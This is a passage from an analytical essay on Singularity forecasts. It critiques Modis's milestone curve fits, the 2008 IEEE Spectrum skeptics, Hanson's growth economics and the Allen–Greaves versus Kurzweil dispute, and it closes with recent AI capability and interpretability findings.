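Modis also applied the S-curve to history as a whole. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he gathered lists of turning points from thirteen sources, among them the astronomer Carl Sagan and the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer. The lists contained 302 events, which he grouped by date into 28 milestones. The first is the Big Bang, and the last three are modern physics, electricity and the car (around 1900); DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy (around 1950); and the internet and the sequencing of the human genome (around 1995). Kurzweil used these data to build a central chart in *The Singularity Is Near*, which Kelly attacked.

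To turn dates into amounts of change, Modis defined the importance of a milestone as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumed that all 28 milestones were equally important. In his units, the change each one brings is therefore one divided by the number of years until the next. The 50 years from 1900 to 1950 give a value of 0.020, and the 45 years from 1950 to 1995 give 0.022. His values for "change" or "complexity" thus contain no information beyond the spacing of the dates.

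He plotted these values against each milestone's number, because on a calendar scale the recent milestones are too close together for a logistic curve to describe them. He fitted both an exponential and the bell-shaped curve that shows how fast a logistic curve is rising at each point, and the two fits lead to very different forecasts.

| Milestone | Logistic fit | Exponential fit |
|---|---|---|
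| 29 | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30 | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31 | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32 | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33 | 2515 | 2021 |

In the exponential fit, each milestone brings about 2.1 times as much change as the one before, so each wait is 2.1 times shorter. The wait after 2009 is 6.5 years, followed by 3.1, 1.5, 0.7 and so on. Even an endless series of these waits adds up to about 12 years, so the amount of change becomes infinite around 2022.

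The same holds whenever the waits shrink by a constant factor r. The time left until the final date T is always r/(r − 1) times the current wait. Change is one divided by the wait, so at a milestone on date t it equals r/(r − 1) divided by T − t. This is the formula for hyperbolic growth, which means that a curve that is exponential per milestone is hyperbolic in calendar time.

The world did not reach infinite change in 2022. In a 2020 update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis counted three milestones that the exponential trend required but that never came. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), he counted five and took their absence as support for the logistic fit. Their absence does refute the hyperbolic extrapolation, but Kurzweil had already rejected that kind of extrapolation. It doesn't single out the logistic curve,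 because a steady rate of one milestone every 45 years would also explain the missing milestones. A hyperbolic trend can also break off, and *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* makes the comparison with world population growth, which did so in the 1960s.

### Modis's caveats

Modis acknowledged that his data were weak. Only one list, Sagan's, covered the whole period with dates. Boyer's had no dates, so Modis supplied them, and another list consisted of Modis's own guesses. One source was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. In 2006, Modis complained that Kurzweil had neither checked the data nor estimated the uncertainties. Kurzweil had also added the average of the earlier lists as though it were another independent source.

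He also admitted that the logistic curve fitted only slightly better than the exponential. The difference came mostly from the last data point, where the exponential predicted a wait of about 29 years and the actual wait was 45. Choosing a different date for the internet would have changed the result.

Modis raised his most damaging caveat at the end of the 2012 chapter. An acquaintance had told him that Facebook belonged on the list, and he wondered whether anyone would remember it, or even the internet, in a thousand years. People remember recent events better than distant ones, and he wrote that this alone would be enough to explain the exponential pattern. If so, the evidence for Modis's peak disappears along with the evidence for Kurzweil's acceleration, since both rest on the same crowding of recent dates. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann had also doubted, in 2008, that technology was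 accelerating.

Modis tried to answer this in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argued that people probably remember the most important events, and that the fit depends mainly on the six most recent milestones, which date from the Renaissance onward and are too recent for any to have been forgotten. This addresses forgetting but not the tendency to divide recent history more finely. A historian writing in 2500 might well treat the transistor, the internet and AI as one event.

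### AI as the next milestone

Modis made his main revision in the 2025 paper. He restricted the study to human history, from the mastery of fire onward, and grouped 128 events into 14 milestones. Twenty-five of the events came from ChatGPT, and he checked and edited them. The fourteenth milestone is AI, which he dated to 2023. His logistic forecast for it was ten years too late and his exponential forecast was fourteen years too early, so the logistic one was slightly closer.

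Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, reports that the shortening of the intervals between milestones has recently slowed. In his table, though, the last three intervals are 46, 46 and 28 years, and the newest is the shortest in the series. He now expects the next comparable milestone around 2050 to 2052, perhaps a cluster of advances in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. He still holds that complexity is at its maximum and about to decline, but in 2012 he put the maximum in the mid-1990s, and the new fit puts it between the internet and AI. The evidence for a decline consists entirely of intervals that have not happened yet, and Modis acknowledges that the decline follows directly from describing the data with a logistic curve.

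Modis offers one possible cause. The yearly increase in world population peaked in 1997, roughly 25 years before his peak in complexity, and a newborn needs about 25 years before contributing much to society. Smaller yearly increases in population would then mean less innovation a generation later. Modis does not claim that this is proof. AI is the technology most likely to break the link between population growth and innovation, because a program can be copied in far less than 25 years. Sandberg concluded from his review of growth models that extremely rapid growth becomes likely once mental capital can be copied.

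### Is AI levelling off?

In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) modeled the running total of well-known AI systems built from 1950 to 2023 as the sum of three S-shaped logistic curves, one for each wave of AI research. They estimated that the current wave would grow fastest in 2024 and level off between 2035 and 2040 unless researchers made a fundamental breakthrough. A count of AI papers gave almost the same dates.

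The study measures how many systems and papers people produce, not what the systems can do. Its data end just before the estimated midpoint, when the ceiling is still hard to determine. The waves also show no sign of the larger curve that Modis expects to bound them. Their fitted ceilings are about 15, 63 and 1,665 systems, each at least four times the one before.

Prices come closer to Kurzweil's preferred measure. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, the research group Epoch AI (September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop. At the average rate, the drop would have been less than 50-fold. These figures rule out any levelling off in price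 so far. They are weaker evidence about the best models, since an ability can become cheap quickly while the best models improve slowly.

Google DeepMind reported that its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Decrypt, October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

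Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, gave a different impression a few weeks later. In an interview covered in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The two accounts may be compatible, since AI could be contributing more while the remaining problems get harder, leaving the overall pace unchanged. The October report deserves more weight on the question of speed because it rested on measurements, while Kavukcuoglu was speaking informally.

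A steady rise on such an index fits neither a runaway nor a plateau. It is consistent with the early part of a logistic curve, which is only 5% below an exponential when growth has reached a twentieth of its ceiling. Modis could still be right that AI will level off, but these measurements don't yet show where.

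## The 2008 IEEE Spectrum skeptics, and Allen and Greaves on the brain's complexity

Kelly and Modis argued about progress in general, but most of the skeptics in IEEE Spectrum's special report of June 2008 looked at particular fields, such as neuroscience and nanotechnology, and thought they were far from what the Singularity's advocates needed. Glenn Zorpette, who introduced the report in *Waiting for the Rapture* (2008), believed a conscious machine was only a matter of time, but he objected to the timetable, which he thought some enthusiasts had shortened so they could hope to escape death themselves.

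### Doubts about brains, progress and nanotechnology

In *The Consciousness Conundrum*, the science writer John Horgan (2008) accepted that supercomputers would soon perform ten quadrillion (10^16) operations per second. Enthusiasts had estimated the same figure for the brain by multiplying a quadrillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, by ten signals per second each. Horgan doubted that this figure measures what a brain does, because nobody knew how the signals encode information. The neuroscientist Eric Kandel told him that "no one has the foggiest notion" how a brain makes a conscious mind.

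That is still true. Christof Koch, another contributor to the report, bet the philosopher David Chalmers in 1998 that scientists would find a clear neural signature of consciousness within 25 years, and he conceded in 2023. Horgan's argument is strong against uploading a person's mind into a computer but weaker against Vinge, since a machine could outthink people without anyone knowing whether it was conscious.

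In *Singular Simplicity*, Alfred Nordmann (2008) denied that technology was accelerating. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, lived to see electric light, cars, airplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer, and over her lifetime child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80%. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had seen less progress, most of it in information technology. He also accused singularitarians of assuming that Moore's law would continue indefinitely and then applying its curve to biology and the cognitive sciences.

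Nordmann's example of brain-computer interfaces can now be checked. Users could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 in 2006, so enthusiasts expected the devices to match speech by 2020. They were wrong about the date, but in 2023 two research teams reported implants that let paralyzed people produce 62 and 78 words a minute, a little under half the speed of conversation. The extrapolation was less foolish than Nordmann made it sound. His example of his grandmother doesn't settle much either. As a reader commenting on the article pointed out, past acceleration is only supporting evidence for a singularity, which depends on whether anyone can build a self-improving AI.

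The physicist Richard Jones (2008), in *Rupturing The Nanotech Rapture*, discussed the tiny robots that Kurzweil expected to repair bodies and connect brains to computers. A single machine placing a million atoms a second would need some 250 billion years to build a pancreas, which has at least 80 billion cells of about 10^14 atoms each. Eric Drexler, the engineer behind the idea, therefore proposed vast numbers of nanoscale machines with rigid gears. Jones agreed that living cells show that complex assembly is possible at that scale, but he thought rigid machinery was the wrong design for the warm, wet interior of a body. In the comments on his blog post *Coming soon (or not)* (2008), he granted that one could construct a vision of the Singularity without Drexler's machines, and Vinge's 1993 argument did not depend on them.

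The magazine also surveyed prominent technologists. Asked when the Singularity would occur, the psychologist Steven Pinker answered "Never, ever", and added that processing power is not "a pixie dust" that solves every problem. Gordon Moore, whose law the enthusiasts relied on, thought it unlikely to happen for a long time, but admitted he did not know why he felt that way. He noted that human evolution had produced hands as well as intellect. Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Palm Computing, expected machines to become more intelligent than humans, but he expected no runaway growth in their intelligence, because intelligence depends on experience and training, and growth always consumes resources.

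Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, doubted that the Singularity would come in the next couple of centuries, but he has since changed his mind. In a 2023 podcast interview he said that recent AI had undermined some of his core beliefs, and that he feared it would soon eclipse humanity. Horgan had not changed his mind when he updated his article, eight years after it first appeared, as *The Singularity and the Neural Code*.

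### Vinge's answer and Hanson's forecasts

Vinge had the last word in the issue. He agreed with Nordmann that anyone who uses trends for outright forecasting risks embarrassment, but he repeated that he would be surprised if the Singularity had not happened by 2030. He also took seriously the roboticist Rodney Brooks's suggestion that computation might be the wrong metaphor for what brains do. If so, Vinge wrote, the error could prevent the Singularity, though research that might lead to it went well beyond formal computation. He preferred to ask which tasks only people could still do, and he borrowed an image from the economist Robin Hanson in which those tasks are dry land and machine abilities are a rising sea. Vinge thought that the land had shrunk from a continent to an archipelago by the end of the twentieth century.

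Hanson's article, *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), accepts the idea of a singularity and tries to predict what would follow it. Hanson defined the event as a sudden jump in the rate of economic growth and counted two since humans appeared. The population of hunter-gatherers doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy every 900 years and the industrial economy every 15. Growth therefore sped up roughly 250-fold the first time and 60-fold the second. Hanson expected another jump of that size to bring the doubling time down to between a week and a month. His ratios give about three weeks to three months, which is slower but still far faster than any growth in history.

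He thought the cause would be cheap copies of human minds. Engineers would scan a brain and simulate it cell by cell, without needing to understand how it thinks. The original machine might cost many billions of dollars, but the first copy only millions and the millionth perhaps thousands or less. Employers would train a few such workers intensively and then copy the best. People's wages might rise while machines still did some tasks badly, then fall below the cost of living once machines could do every task well. The wealth of anyone who owned land or a business that made machines would grow about as fast as the economy. Some of the simulated workers might have bodies a few millimeters tall, so that billions could live in the space of one skyscraper.

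These forecasts directly challenge Vinge's claim that what follows the Singularity can't be foreseen. Hanson assumed that minds would still compete for scarce land, energy and computing power, and asked what that implies for wages and rents. He could do this without guessing what any machine would think, just as a weak chess player can predict that Deep Blue will win without knowing which moves it will make.

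Hanson's method is limited, though, because his workers are copies of people and so want roughly what people want. Vinge would call them weakly superhuman, meaning human minds running fast, but his wall across the future depended on minds of a different kind. Hanson's method should still work for those minds where they face the same scarcities, but it is less useful for predicting what they would want. His numbers remain untested because no such jump in growth has happened.

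### Allen and Greaves's premises

Three years later, in October 2011, Paul Allen and Mark Greaves used doubts like Horgan's to argue about when the singularity might arrive. Allen had founded a brain research institute in Seattle in 2003 and knew how slowly such research went.

Allen and Greaves first argued that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is not a physical law. It describes past rates of progress, they wrote, and such laws "will work until they don't". Even if hardware kept improving on schedule, they argued, the Singularity would need much smarter software, because running the software of 2011 faster would not produce a mind.

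Allen and Greaves's argument depends mostly on its second premise, that such software requires "a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition", a passage quoted in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011). AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* reports that they discussed duplicating a brain or building something equivalent from scratch as ways around this requirement. They argued against duplication by comparing brains to birds, a comparison that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not let anyone simulate its flight, because a simulation also has to capture how the parts work together. They thought a complete map of a brain would be insufficient for the same reason.

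Allen and Greaves cited AI's record as evidence against building intelligence from scratch. Programs did one thing well but failed outside it. The best medical diagnosis systems held very detailed knowledge of the human body but could not work out that a tightrope walker must have good balance. They concluded that AI researchers, too, would have to learn what makes human cognition flexible.

Allen and Greaves next described the complexity brake. In their account, scientists need more and more specialized knowledge as they go deeper into a natural system, and have to keep extending their theories in more complicated ways. Discovery is also irregular, with long stretches of slow laboratory work between unpredictable insights. Kurzweil thought that each advance speeds up the next, but Allen and Greaves thought that each advance in brain science also reveals how much remains to be learned, and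 that this effect is large enough to prevent steady acceleration.

Allen and Greaves therefore expected both the understanding of the brain and the software that depends on it to develop slowly. They predicted that people at the end of the century would still be wondering whether the Singularity was near. They never claimed that it was impossible or that its consequences would be foreseeable.

### Kurzweil's reply

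Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read his book. He compared his law of accelerating returns to the laws of thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of a single gas molecule, yet the gas as a whole behaves very regularly, and he thought the same was true of individual research projects and technology as a whole. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a gas's averages are stable only when an enormous number of molecules move almost independently. Research projects are far fewer and influence one another. Nordmann had also noted that Moore's law held partly because chipmakers adopted it as a road map and spent heavily to keep to it.

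Kurzweil's better argument was about the brain's design. Allen and Greaves had written that evolution and experience individually refine every neural circuit. Kurzweil replied that this could not be true of the inborn design, which has to fit in the genome. He estimated that the genome holds only tens of millions of bytes of design information for a brain with about 100 trillion connections. He concluded that most of the wiring must repeat a limited number of patterns, which scientists could learn once and apply many times.

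That does limit how long the recipe is, but a short recipe can produce something very hard to understand. The program that trains a language model, for example, is short enough for a small team to write, but the finished model contains billions of numbers that no one wrote and whose roles are mostly obscure. Kurzweil was right that a compact design can be enough to produce intelligence, though Allen and Greaves were also right that someone who knows the design may still not understand the result.

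Kurzweil also remarked in passing that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain performs similar functions. Other critics made this their main point. Lincoln Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that people can model and simulate systems they do not understand. A commenter in the forum thread *Why the singularity is hard and won’t be happening on schedule* thought Allen was too concerned with replicating human intelligence, and guessed that by the time a program could make the inference about the tightrope walker, strong AI would not be far off.

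### Software without a theory of the mind

The premise about hardware has mostly held up. Japan's K computer passed ten quadrillion operations per second in 2011, the speed Horgan had discussed, but it was no closer to having a mind than slower computers were. Better software was necessary, as Allen and Greaves said, but hardware contributed more than they allowed, because much of the later progress came from running fairly simple learning methods on far more data and far faster chips.

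Their second premise has failed. In 2008 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky told Horgan that computers could not even distinguish cats from dogs unless someone explicitly and painstakingly programmed them to. Six years later, the winning program in a public contest correctly classified about 99% of photographs of cats and dogs. Its designer had trained a neural network, a web of simple units whose connections have adjustable strengths, instead of writing rules about ears or whiskers. During training, a computer compares the network's answer for each picture with the correct label and adjusts the strengths slightly to reduce the error. After enough pictures, the network also classifies new ones correctly.

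Language models learn in much the same way, except that they predict the next word of a text instead of a label. Developers then train them further on people's judgments of their answers and on problems with checkable solutions. Neuroscience inspired the first artificial neurons, but none of this training required a theory of how people think. Developers relied instead on the written record of human thinking, which Allen and Greaves overlooked and to which Kelly traces the models' intelligence.

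AI systems can now do far more than answer the tightrope walker example. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day. It got 49 right. In the same month, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture of computer science that a basic kind of logic problem takes exponentially long to solve. An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

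In 2008, Brooks proposed that a true artificial general intelligence would need the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. He thought this might take ten years or a hundred. AI passed the language test several years ago and does very well at recognizing objects. Dexterity has improved more slowly, which fits Moore's remark about hands.

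The Singularity may still not arrive by 2045. A defender of Allen and Greaves could argue that today's systems lack something that only a theory of cognition will supply. In 2011 that looked like a reasonable lesson from fifty years of disappointing programs, but now it is a guess about what is still missing.

### The brake on understanding

Allen and Greaves were much closer to the truth about brain science. In 2008 Hanson cited the neuroscientist Henry Markram's Blue Brain project as impressive progress. The next year Markram said that a detailed simulation of the human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union later funded the ten-year Human Brain Project, which grew out of Markram's plans. It ended in 2023 with useful maps and tools but no simulated human brain.

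Brain mapping has advanced considerably. Biologists published the wiring of a roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the first complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In April 2025 a group that included Allen's institute published a map of one cubic millimeter of mouse cortex, about a five-hundredth of the animal's brain, with some 500 million connections.

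A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly's. Between the worm and the fly, the size of the largest completely mapped brain or nervous system doubled about every 4.3 years. At that rate, a complete map of the human brain would arrive around 2107. Two points are very weak evidence of a trend, and Nordmann could fairly object to the extrapolation, but the date is at least compatible with Allen and Greaves's pessimism.

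Later research gives less support to their comparison with bird anatomy. Biologists still can't derive all of the worm's behavior from its wiring, as Allen and Greaves would have expected. But in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) built a simple simulation from the fly's wiring and the chemical signals its neurons probably use. It correctly predicted which neurons respond to taste and help start feeding. Wiring can therefore reveal more than Allen and Greaves thought, at least for simple behavior in a small brain.

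Researchers made the fly and mouse maps with the help of AI that traced cells through stacks of microscope images. Allen and Greaves expected scientists to understand the brain before building AI, but scientists are now studying the brain with AI built without that understanding.

Evidence for the brake also comes from outside neuroscience. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) calculated that doubling the density of a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The doublings continued because companies hired the extra researchers. The brake slows progress only if effort grows more slowly than difficulty, and if AI systems could do research, companies could add effort by running more copies of them. The brake is therefore a reason to doubt that runaway progress will come easily, but it does not set a limit on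 progress.

AI provides the most telling evidence, because researchers can read every number in a neural network, change any of them and rerun the same test, while neuroscientists can record only a small part of a living brain at once. If missing data were the only obstacle, AI researchers should have explained these networks by now. Jack Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, is shifting from full explanation toward safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months. The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

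Allen and Greaves expected slow understanding to postpone superhuman AI. Instead, capability has advanced faster than understanding, and developers now release systems they cannot fully explain. This gives some support to Vinge's claim about foresight, which Allen and Greaves never disputed. The support is limited because people can often predict what a system will do without knowing how it works, just as owners can often predict what their dogs will do.
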